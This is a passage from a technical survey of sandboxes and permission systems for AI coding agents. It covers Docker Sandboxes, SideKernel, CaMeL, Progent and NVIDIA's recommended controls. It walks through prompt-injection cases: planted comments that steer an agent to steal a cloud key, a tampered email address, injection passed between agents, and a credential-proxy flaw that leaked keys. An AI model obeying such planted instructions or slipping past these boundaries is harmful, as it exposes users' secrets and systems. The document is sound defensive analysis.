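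Start-up time matters little if the developer keeps one microVM for a whole session. File access can also affect performance, because the agent's requests to read project files stored on the host have to cross the virtual machine's boundary. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* overlooks this when it claims that with near-instant starts "there is no performance reason to run outside it". According to Docker's *Architecture*, Docker Sandboxes caches file reads on the host to speed up commands such as `git status`, which checks a large number of files.

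### How Docker Sandboxes works

Docker released the local version of Docker Sandboxes in January 2026. It is free to use, but its source code is not public. Docker's *Isolation layers* lists five layers of protection: the virtual machine, the network, the Docker Engine, the project folder and the credential proxy.

The Docker Engine is the background service that builds and runs containers. On Linux, a program that can send commands to the host's Docker Engine can usually take over the host, so exempting Docker from a sandbox such as Claude Code's is dangerous. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can build and run containers inside the microVM but has no direct access to the host's engine.

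The project folder is the agent's main route to the host's files, and Docker Sandboxes can share it in two ways. In direct mode, the agent edits the real files on the host. In clone mode, the agent can read the host's repository but makes its changes in a separate copy, and the developer fetches them afterwards. Direct mode is more convenient, but a mistaken delete command destroys real files. An agent could also change a build script that the developer later runs on the host, outside the microVM. Clone mode lets the developer review the changes first.

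Network traffic goes through a proxy on the host, which applies the developer's rules. Docker blocks UDP and ICMP (the protocol behind `ping`), and no rule can allow either. Connections that don't use web protocols, such as SSH logins, need a rule that names the address and port.

Docker's proxy decrypts each encrypted web request, checks which host it is for and encrypts it again. It can therefore check more than Claude Code's proxy, which normally leaves traffic encrypted, but it can also read what the agent sends to permitted sites, including sites that need no key.

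The same proxy keeps real keys out of the microVM. As with nono's phantom tokens, the agent holds a placeholder, and Docker adds the real key on the host after checking the destination against the network rules.

In the example of the developer with the failing test, an agent following the planted instruction would not find the cloud key, because the home directory is not in the microVM. The agent could still put passwords from the project's settings files in the pull request, which a separate kernel doesn't prevent.

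#### What else crosses the boundary

Docker Sandboxes can share more than the project with the host. If the developer uses an SSH agent, Docker forwards its socket into the microVM. Programs there can't read the private keys, but they may be able to use the SSH agent as a confused deputy, as in Landlock sandboxes before Linux 7.1. The network rules reduce the risk, because the AI agent can't open an SSH connection to a server unless a rule permits it.

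Docker can also connect the microVM to a store of skills on the host, and the agent can read and change those skills. The store remains after the sandbox is gone, so a hijacked agent might alter a skill that another session uses later, much as a planted note can persist in an assistant's memory.

Local MCP servers run on the host, and Docker's *Security model* tells users to treat them as trusted. A server that can read the whole home directory can fetch the cloud key for the agent, and the microVM does not prevent this.

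The published flaws in Docker Sandboxes also suggest that these connections are the weaker part of the boundary. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes*, a third-party list, had 12 vulnerabilities for 2026 by mid-November, with an average severity of 6.6 out of 10. None is described as a guest kernel flaw. Five involve host files or folders that the sandbox could influence, two involve traffic that got past the network rules, and two involve credentials.

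The most severe flaw on the list scored 9.4. On macOS, the service that shares folders with the microVM did not reliably confine the agent to the shared folder, so a hostile program could read or change other files on the host. Another flaw, fixed in version 0.50.0, was that some of Docker's own commands ran Git on the host without first neutralising the project's Git configuration, which an agent in direct mode could change. Codex protects the `.git` folder because of the same risk.

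INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a simpler mistake. A developer could share an extra folder as read-only, but Docker enforced the restriction only inside the microVM. The folder remained writable on the host's side, so a program in the sandbox could bypass the restriction. Limits on a hostile agent with administrator rights have to be enforced on the host, because the agent may control everything inside the microVM.

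The Hacker News covered a broader case of a shared host folder undoing the separation. Researchers at Accomplish AI reported in July 2026 that local Claude Cowork sessions on macOS exposed the whole host disk to the virtual machine. Anthropic closed the report as informative without a fix, although Cowork now runs in the cloud by default.

### CVE-2026-136998: approved keys, unapproved destinations

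Docker lets people package an agent's configuration as a kit and share it. A kit can use the developer's keys if the developer approves. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), a disclosure by Peyton Kennedy, describes how a later update to a kit the developer had approved once could send the real key to an attacker.

When the developer approved a service, Docker recorded which domains could receive the key. On later runs, it checked for this approval but not whether the destination was still one of those domains. If an update changed the destination, the proxy would add the real key and send it to the new address without asking for approval again. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the security log did not show that the proxy had added a key, so the request looked legitimate.

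The isolation worked throughout, but the authorisation failed. The agent didn't have to escape from the microVM or read the key, because a trusted process on the host sent the key for it. The proxy had permission to use the key and let the kit set the destination, which made the proxy another confused deputy. Docker's reuse of an earlier approval also went against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, because approval to send a key to one company doesn't cover sending it to another.

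The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker introduced it in version 0.43.0 and fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the new version restricts kits to the approved destinations. It also fails closed, treating an approval with no recorded destination as missing.

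Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key for Anthropic's service. PCQuest notes that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. A thief could run up charges with a stolen model key, or read private code with a stolen GitHub token if its permissions allowed. Installing the fix doesn't secure a key that has already leaked, so anyone who updated a third-party kit while using an affected version should check their accounts for unusual activity and replace any key that may have leaked.

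Docker's *release notes* mention signed kits, but a signature might not have prevented this attack, because the publisher could have turned malicious or lost control of the account. The destination check has to work even when the kit comes from the expected publisher.

### Why people leave agents unconfined

Prasakis built SideKernel because he thought existing microVM sandboxes were too cumbersome for people who use coding agents on a Mac. Before building it, he surveyed 80 people online, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of these agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Docker Sandboxes was the most common choice among current users, with 12 people, followed by full virtual machines with 9 and nono with 7. Respondents could choose more than one.

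Prasakis recruited people for the informal survey through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and a course forum and Slack channels at his university. A third of the agent users worked in security. He therefore expects that fewer than 38.2% of agent users in general have a sandbox, and says the results are not statistically generalisable.

The survey may also have undercounted sandbox use. Seven of the 35 people who answered "never" gave as a reason that their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so they may have been using it without counting it. Codex turns its sandbox on by default, and 26 respondents used Codex. The result is therefore better evidence of how many people chose a separate sandbox than of how many agents ran without limits.

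The 33 current and former users named these difficulties most often:

- Eight had to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch.
- Eight had trouble with networking, including reaching a web server inside the sandbox from the host.
- Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host.

Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed their computer. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Six of the seven people who had given up said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

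These answers support making sandboxes more convenient, at least to keep the people who try them. They explain less convincingly why most people don't start. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it and 11 knew of no good options. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. A sandbox that is on by default in the agent would reach more of these people than one they have to find and install.

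### How SideKernel works

SideKernel starts a new Linux microVM when the developer runs a command in a project directory. It automatically shares that directory with the microVM, which has Claude Code preinstalled, so a session starts much as it would outside the sandbox. It also copies in the developer's skills and plugins. SideKernel currently supports only Claude Code.

Prasakis also separates protecting the host from preventing leaks. He counts protecting outside systems from a hijacked agent as part of securing the boundary with outside networks.

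SideKernel is stricter at the boundary with the host. The agent can request a file from outside the project, and the developer gets a prompt on the Mac. A credential proxy on the host supplies the Claude login. The login can enter the microVM only if the developer first logs in from inside it. SideKernel then moves the credentials to the Mac's keychain and immediately deletes them from the microVM.

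Some of SideKernel's conveniences weaken that boundary. If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac's local address. This helps with testing websites, but Prasakis accepts that a malicious agent could use it to expose a harmful service to the developer. SideKernel can also save installed packages and settings for future sessions. This loses some of the benefit of starting afresh, because a malicious package would carry over into each new microVM.

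Protection against leaks is much more limited. A switch can block all outside traffic except to Anthropic's service, but users can't allow just a few other sites as well. To open a pull request, the developer with the failing test would have to leave the network open, and the agent could then send the project's files to any server. The agent still couldn't reach the cloud key in the home directory.

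### The 23 tests

Prasakis turned the three main difficulties from the survey into 23 tests. Each one checked whether a sandbox had a built-in way to do something, such as keep an installed package after a restart or paste an image into Claude Code. He started with a list of 22 tools, including his own, and tested the ones that run locally on a Mac in microVMs and give the developer an interactive shell, except VibeBox, which he could not get to work.

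| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Setup (9 tests) | Total (23 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis designed and ran the tests and also built SideKernel, one of the products tested, and he acknowledges the bias this introduces. The tests are based on the problems he designed SideKernel to solve, so it was likely to score well. He tried to limit the bias by fixing the criteria in advance and giving a pass for any documented feature, however awkward it was to use. At least one of his decisions helped his competitors. He passed three other sandboxes on the test for bringing in an outside file, even though they need a command on the host, which his written definition of the test rules out.

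The tie between Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel is misleading for anyone mainly interested in security, because every test counts equally. Docker Sandboxes failed four tests, all about convenience: noticing when a file changes on the host, copying text out, pasting images in, and reusing the host's Claude login. SideKernel also failed four. One was the file-change test, but the other three concern security: an allowlist of destinations, which can stop an agent from contacting an attacker's server; a record of the sites contacted; and a store for the developer's own secrets.

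None of the tests tried to break out of a sandbox. SideKernel has had no formal security review, and Prasakis had tested it only on Macs with M1 and M4 chips running one version of macOS. He wrote the code with help from Claude and plans to make it open source. Until other people have examined SideKernel, the case for its security rests on the general design of microVMs. The vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes show that a sandbox built on that design can still have security flaws in the parts around the microVM.

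### Why Prasakis does not rank Seatbelt against microVMs

Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate programs more strongly than containers do, but he doesn't claim that they isolate programs more strongly than Seatbelt does. A program under Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as it would in a container, but the kernel also enforces a detailed policy on what the program can do. He argues that a comparison with Seatbelt has to specify the threat, and he leaves that comparison for a separate study.

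Whether a microVM protects better than a Seatbelt sandbox probably depends on the threat. A microVM has a clear advantage against a flaw in the host's kernel. If a planted instruction tells the agent to send out the project's source code, a Seatbelt sandbox that allows only a few network destinations would protect the developer better than SideKernel with its network open. A microVM with equally narrow network rules would not have that disadvantage, and Docker Sandboxes can have such rules.

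The choice can also depend on the agent's task. SideKernel runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test a native Mac application, while Seatbelt can confine an agent that uses the Mac's own development tools.

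## CaMeL: permissions on data and tool calls

A process sandbox can't distinguish a wanted action from an unwanted one if its rules permit both. An email assistant has to read and send messages, so a planted instruction can lead it to send a confidential document to a stranger without breaking any file or network rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that gVisor and microVMs have this weakness. The same weakness explains the unwanted messages in Pirch and colleagues' test of NemoClaw.

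A runtime can block the wrong email and allow the right one only if it has a record of where the recipient's address came from and who may see the attachment. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks both.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on an idea of Simon Willison's, in which the model that decides what to do never reads text from strangers. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

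1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent may make for this task, along with any conditions and loops.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, and the planning model doesn't see what the variable contains.
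3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a name from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model can't call tools. It returns its answer in a form that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The label follows the data, so an address that the quarantined model finds in an email is still marked as coming from that email.
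5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. The policy is a Python function that examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

The CaMeL paper calls the labels "capabilities". This is a third meaning of the word, different from Hardy's and nono's, because a label describes a piece of data.

An instruction planted in an email can reach only the quarantined model. It may make that model return a false answer, but it can't add a step to the program. If the program has no step that forwards the inbox, an instruction to forward the inbox has no effect. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Untrusted data can still affect which of the planned branches the interpreter takes.

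### A planted address in the meeting notes

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The planning model might write this program, simplified here:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = read_file(title)
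send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Several people can edit the notes, and one of them, an attacker, has replaced Bob's address with their own. The attack doesn't change the program, because the planning model never saw the notes. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the interpreter fetches the document.

Suppose the policy for `send_email` requires that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. The document's label lists only the employee and Bob as readers, so the interpreter blocks the last line, which would have sent the document to the attacker's address. If nobody had changed the notes, the address would have been Bob's and the interpreter would have sent the email.

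Separating the two models would not have been enough to stop this attack, because the program was meant to send one email to the address in the notes. The labels make it possible to block the email, but they protect only what the policy covers. If the attacker had left Bob's address alone and changed the title to that of another document Bob may read, this policy would have allowed the email, and Bob would have received the wrong document.

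A stricter policy can refuse any recipient that comes from an untrusted source, as one of Nikolaou and colleagues' sample rules does for direct messages. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents and data flow, has a similar example in which an address taken from an email stays untrusted. The stricter policy would block the attack, but also the legitimate email, because Bob's real address comes from the same notes. The planning model would have to look Bob up in an address book that the policy trusts, or the employee would have to confirm the address.

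CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so its planning model would have accepted the malicious prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise. A policy on who may receive credentials might still have blocked the transfer.

Some leaks don't pass through a call's arguments. Tallam and Miller point out that if a secret determines how many times a program contacts a website, someone who can see the site's logs can work out the secret by counting the requests. A policy that examines only the contents of each call would miss this leak.

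### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts that an agent operates with tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. Each security test combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as getting a copy of the user's calendar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that the benchmark now has over 900 such combinations. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. When the agent finishes, a fixed program checks what happened, such as whether an email was sent or money was moved, so no model has to judge the result.

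Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, without saying which models it used. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports that CaMeL's published code completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), though none of the 629 attacks succeeded. The completion rates may differ because of the models or because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup.

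Fixed attacks are also a weak test, since a defence may stop only the wording it has seen before. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted its attacks to ten defences on five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It found CaMeL the most effective defence overall. If CaMeL's policies are right, rewording an instruction doesn't help an attacker, because CaMeL tracks where data came from and doesn't try to recognise suspicious text. But on four of the five models, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks with CaMeL than with any other defence. Some of the researchers had built ROPE, one of the competing defences, so their finding that CaMeL was the most effective is a little more credible than their figures for how much it reduced task completion.

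All five are small, cheap models, and the loss may be smaller with better ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL lost fewer tasks as the models became more capable, and that the loss was modest for the strongest.

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because the planning model has to write a whole program where an ordinary agent writes a short tool call. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) ran CaMeL on a smaller set of tests but considered it impractical for the full set, which was several times larger.

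#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and that protection doesn't automatically extend to agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running under CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to also email the information to an outside address.

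The coordinating agent's program handled the summary as untrusted data, but then put it into the text of its request to the notification agent without passing on the untrusted label. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instructions, and the data keeps its label. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are nearly the same, so the benchmark contains few attacks of the kind they demonstrated. They ran the tests without any policies, so the figures reflect only the separation of planning from untrusted text, not the checks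 on labels.

### Progent: an ordinary agent with checked tool calls

CaMeL replaces the agent loop with a program. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the loop and checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs. The model still reads untrusted text and chooses its next action as it goes. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user `alice`. Progent applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and refuses any call that no rule covers.

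The rules have to change with the task, so Progent has a model write them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says:

1. The first policy lets the agent search for that email and nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack. They give the agent new permissions, so they need approval.
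3. The agent finds that the account is called `alice`. The model proposes restricting Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies the restriction without asking.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent refuses and tells the agent to continue with the task.
5. The agent posts the summary.

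If the planted instruction had also fooled the model that writes the rules, that model might have proposed a rule for sending email, and that rule would have needed approval too. Progent decides whether a new policy needs approval without relying on a model's judgement. It applies the new policy automatically only if it allows no tool call that the current policy would refuse. It checks for such calls with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula.

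In a test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent approved every request for more permissions in these tests, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the first policy was kept throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval, so a user would see far fewer prompts than with a check on every command. That might reduce approval fatigue, but a reviewer in an experiment is probably more attentive than someone trying to finish their work.

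These are Shi and colleagues' own results against fixed attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time. In the SecureClaw comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks got through. A developer who chooses Progent over CaMeL therefore gives up some security for an agent that completes more tasks.

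#### Misuse that the rules allow

Progent checks the arguments of a call but doesn't track where they came from. If the task requires an email to Alice, a planted instruction could change the email's text, and a rule that checks only the recipient would still allow the email. nono's per-tool policies have the same gap. CaMeL can close part of it, because it would label the text as containing private data or coming from a stranger.

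Some attacks work without any forbidden tool calls or data. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a product page that tricks a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. CaMeL's quarantined model could be tricked in the same way while reading the page. A policy could require the user to confirm the purchase, but the user would be confirming a recommendation that the attacker had influenced.

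Neither system checks whether the agent's final answer is true. Tallam and Miller describe an agent summarizing a document that contains a hidden instruction to forward a file. The summary might repeat the instruction as though it were part of the task, and a person who trusted the summary might then send the file.

### Who writes the policies

Both systems depend on correctly written rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its hand-written policies, and that a model updating them after reading hostile text may loosen them by mistake. Progent's approval step addresses the risk from updates, unless the approver accepts everything. The reliance on hand-written policies is harder to address. The Agent-Sentry researchers had to write new ones for three agents, which handled GitHub, shopping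 and everyday tasks, because Progent's published policies didn't cover them. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent CaMeL policies, and recommend shared rules that several tools can use. They work for a security vendor, but their prediction is believable because firewall rules can develop the same problems.

Christodorescu and colleagues warned that vague requests make it harder to choose the right policy, and Ma and colleagues' results support this. In Ma and colleagues' tests, attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, such as by asking it to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. Progent resisted attacks on such tasks, partly because its policies often allowed only tools for reading. With only those tools, the agent may be unable to do what is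 on the list.

A CaMeL policy can also stop a task late, after the agent has spent time and money on it. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent investigates a security alert and then needs the company's response team to approve disconnecting a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only when the agent tries to disconnect the computer. CaMeLoT, their addition to CaMeL, checks the whole program before it runs and sends any violation back to the planning model, which can add the missing step. It checks a simplified version of the program, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

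### Planning work that depends on what the agent finds

CaMeL's planning model has to predict what the task will need. That is feasible for sending Bob a document but hard when each step depends on the last. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), two of whom are also CaMeL authors, accept that the design has a fundamental limit when the untrusted data itself specifies the steps. The request to do whatever Alice's email says is an example.

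They reply that less of the work is unpredictable than it seems. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where the planning model can't know in advance which window will be open or whether a website will display a cookie notice. It can still list the likely possibilities and write a branch for each. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, the approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models working without it. That is respectable for a planner that can't see the screen, but few users would accept it for daily work.

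The extra branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could send the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan already included a step for clicking on such notices. CaMeL would normally rely on a policy to stop this. But enforcing a policy requires knowing what an action does, and a click at a certain point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious page.

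### Why a shell command is hard to check

A shell command has a similar problem. The policy for `send_email` can check the recipient because it is a separate argument, but a shell tool's only argument is a command, which can contain a whole program or run one from a file. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL assumes tools have clear meanings, which a general-purpose shell does not.

For the developer with the failing test, the planning model could write a program that runs the tests and applies corrections from the quarantined model until the tests pass, then opens a pull request. The planted comment couldn't add a step that reads the cloud key. But the quarantined model would read the comment while writing the correction, which is code. If the comment led the model to include a line that opens the key file, the next test run would execute that line, and the interpreter would register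 only the planned step of running the tests.

Labels don't solve this either, because the tests can read any file their process can open, and the interpreter can't track which files influenced the output. If it labelled the output as containing everything the process could read, a sensible policy would never let the agent use that output in a public pull request. Labelling the output as free of secrets could let the key leak. Running the tests in a process sandbox that blocks access to the key file makes the labels more useful, because the output then can't contain the key. Sandlock's staged pipelines can provide this separation.

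Another answer is to check the action at a point where its meaning is clearer. Christodorescu and colleagues cite ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests that clicks produce, rather than to the clicks themselves. This also works for a shell command's web requests, and nono's endpoint rules for `gh` work in much the same way. It doesn't help with a command that damages local files.

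Progent can match patterns in a command's text, but this has the same weakness as nono's old list of blocked commands. Its test with OpenHands, which can work as a coding agent, used AgentDojo's office and banking tasks, so it doesn't show how well Progent works on coding tasks. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands through a proxy between the agent and its outside tools, and they acknowledge that this arrangement can't check the agent's built-in tools, which in many coding agents include the shell.

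## What the designs share and where they differ

A process sandbox and a system like CaMeL complement each other, because the sandbox can limit what a shell command reads and CaMeL can tell Bob's address from an attacker's. Both put the limits in software that the model's text can't change. Coding agents have been moving the same way. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of them in April and July 2026 and found that rules about behaviour had moved from the model's written instructions into configuration.

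Configuration helps only if it covers the right things. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, has published a list of controls that can be used to compare the designs.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory because they stop the most serious attacks that start with prompt injection:

- Network access only to known destinations. This prevents data theft and remote control of the machine. NVIDIA also recommends sending name lookups only to trusted servers, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.
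- No writes outside the workspace, which is normally the project directory. As well as shell start-up files, this protects Git's settings, which could redirect data to an attacker's address, and the user's own programs folder, where a fake copy of Python could run in place of the real one.
- No writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and a harmful hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who downloads it. NVIDIA wants only the user to edit these files, by hand, with no way for the agent to ask for an exception.

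The other six are recommended:

- No reads outside the workspace, so that a hijacked agent can't explore the machine or find keys.
- A sandbox around the whole application, including hooks, MCP servers and skills, because anything left outside has the user's full access. Where possible, these should run under a separate user account.
- A separate kernel, so that a flaw in the host's kernel doesn't expose the host.
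- A new approval each time the agent wants to exceed its limits. A harmless first request says little about the next one.
- Secrets supplied from outside the sandbox, since an agent can't leak a key it never held.
- Regular clearing out of the sandbox, because code and secrets build up in one that stays in use.

Asking for approval every time could bring back approval fatigue, so NVIDIA's approach is to make requests rare. The agent works freely in the project, an administrator permits a few specific exceptions, and some files stay off limits whatever the user approves. Only the remaining cases need a person's approval.

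### How five systems measure up

In this table, "default" means the control works without extra configuration, and "partly" means it leaves a significant gap. The entries for Claude Code apply when the user has turned on its sandbox.

| Control | Claude Code | Codex | nono | OpenShell | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version or date checked | 2.1.285, 21 October 2026 | Undated documentation | README, 26 July 2026 | Documentation, 25 June 2026 | Undated documentation; 0.55.0 came out on 30 November 2026 |
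| Network limits | Default | Default | Default in published profiles | Default | Option |
| No writes outside the workspace | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default |
| No writes to agent configuration | Default | Default | Partly | Option | Partly |
| No reads outside the workspace | Option | Option | Default | Default | Default |
| Whole agent inside | Option | Partly | Default | Default | Default, except local MCP servers |
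| Separate kernel | Hosted version | No | No | Option | Default |
| New approval for each exception | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Secrets kept outside | Option | Hosted version removes them | Option | Default for model keys | Default for model keys |
| Clearing out the sandbox | No | No | No | Option | Option |

The built-in sandboxes protect configuration files best because their makers know which files matter. This is harder for an outer sandbox, since the agent runtime inside it has to save its own settings somewhere. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this problem with the company's sandbox runtime, a separate program that can confine the whole Claude Code process. Users have to let Claude Code write to its own settings directory. Unless they then deny writes to the sensitive parts of that directory, a hijacked session can leave a hook there that runs unsandboxed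 next time. On Linux, the sandbox runtime also sets its list of protected project files at startup, so it doesn't protect those in repositories that the agent creates later.

nono's users face much the same problem on Linux, where Landlock can't exclude a file from a writable directory. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent's own settings are inside the microVM, but in direct mode the project's configuration files are the real ones on the host.

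The built-in sandboxes do less to limit what an agent can read. Claude Code now has one setting that hides the home directory and other places where users keep files. Anthropic's documentation also describes how to give commands a placeholder instead of a real key, but this depends on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic. On a Mac, this works only for keys in environment variables. Claude Code blocks files that contain keys, so tools that use those files to log in stop working.

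The University of Vermont's guide for its own users, *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, says the most common mistake is assuming that the built-in sandbox restricts everything.

A workspace can also be larger than the word "default" suggests. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes a configuration that makes a whole `~/development` folder writable. The configuration usefully rules out full-access mode, but an agent fixing one project's test could still alter every other project in the folder.

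### The pull-request example in four designs

Suppose the developer whose project contains the failing test and the planted comment about the cloud key tries four setups: Codex with its default settings; nono with separate policies for Git and `gh`; Docker Sandboxes in clone mode, with a credential proxy and a short list of allowed hosts; and CaMeL with no process sandbox around the tests.

The agent starts by reading the test. In Codex, nono and Docker Sandboxes, the model that chooses the next action also reads the comment, and the sandbox doesn't stop the comment from changing the model's plan. In CaMeL, the comment can't change the plan, but it can influence the correction that the quarantined model writes.

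Next, the agent looks for the key. Codex's sandbox lets it read the key file, and the contents go to the model provider with the rest of the command's output. Under nono, the kernel blocks the read. In Docker Sandboxes, the file isn't in the microVM. With either of these two tools, the agent can still read any passwords in the project's settings files. CaMeL's program has no step for reading the key, but harmful code in the correction could read it during the tests, which run here with the developer's full permissions.

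The agent then tries to contact the attacker's address. Codex blocks the connection and asks for approval, so the attack can continue only if the developer or the reviewing model approves it. The proxies in nono and Docker Sandboxes refuse the connection because the address isn't on their allowlists. CaMeL's plan has no step that sends the key anywhere, but the unconfined test could send it without the interpreter detecting it.

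Opening the pull request is harder to control because the developer wants it to happen:

- Codex has to ask before it commits and uploads the change. The developer is expecting these requests. If the comment had told the agent to put the cloud key in the pull request, a developer who approved without checking would publish it.
- With nono, only `gh` can use the GitHub token, so a malicious package in the tests can't. If the token covers one repository, the agent can't change others. It can still publish a password from the project's settings, but not the cloud key.
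- In Docker Sandboxes, the proxy adds the GitHub token to matching requests from the microVM, so the tests may be able to use it too. The planted instruction could then affect every repository that the token covers. Docker also makes stored service secrets available to all future sandboxes by default, though a developer can limit one to a single sandbox.
- CaMeL can refuse to publish a settings file if its label says that only the developer may read it. It can't reliably label a secret that the tests copied into another file.

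The developer can avoid much of this by opening the pull request personally. VSHN's read-only GitHub token makes this necessary, because the agent can prepare a change but can't upload it.

An agent can still write harmful code in any of the four setups. If the planted comment leads it to add a few bad lines to the fix, those lines run with the developer's full permissions as soon as somebody runs the tests in an ordinary terminal. The project's build servers may run them too. Someone has to review the change or keep running it in a sandbox.

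### Boundaries, permissions and missing rules

| Design | Where the boundary lies | What a permission can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | Around shell commands; Codex also limits its file tools | A directory, a host or a type of command |
| nono | Around the agent, with separate boundaries for controlled tools | A path, a host, a type of web request or one tool's arguments |
| OpenShell | Around the agent's container or virtual machine | A path, or a host and port for a particular program |
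| Docker Sandboxes | Around a virtual machine | A shared folder, a host or a stored secret |
| CaMeL | Between the planning model and untrusted data, and before each tool call | One tool call, judged by where its data came from |

Smaller units come closer to least privilege, but somebody has to write more rules.

#### Who can widen the limits

nolabs says that an agent can't widen a tool's policy from inside a nono session. The user can. nono's documentation for version 0.44.0 includes an option that keeps a profile but lifts its network limits for one run. With NVIDIA's OpenShell, an operator's approval becomes a lasting part of the sandbox's policy.

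In Claude Code, a repository's settings can loosen the sandbox, for example by exempting commands from it, though those commands still go through permission checks. The settings take effect only after the developer trusts the folder, but the developer may not read them first. An administrator can require the sandbox in a way that makes Claude Code ignore such settings, and individual users can do the same when they start Claude Code. Developers who work on strangers' repositories should do this, because those settings come from the repository, as the planted comment does.

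#### What happens when a rule is missing

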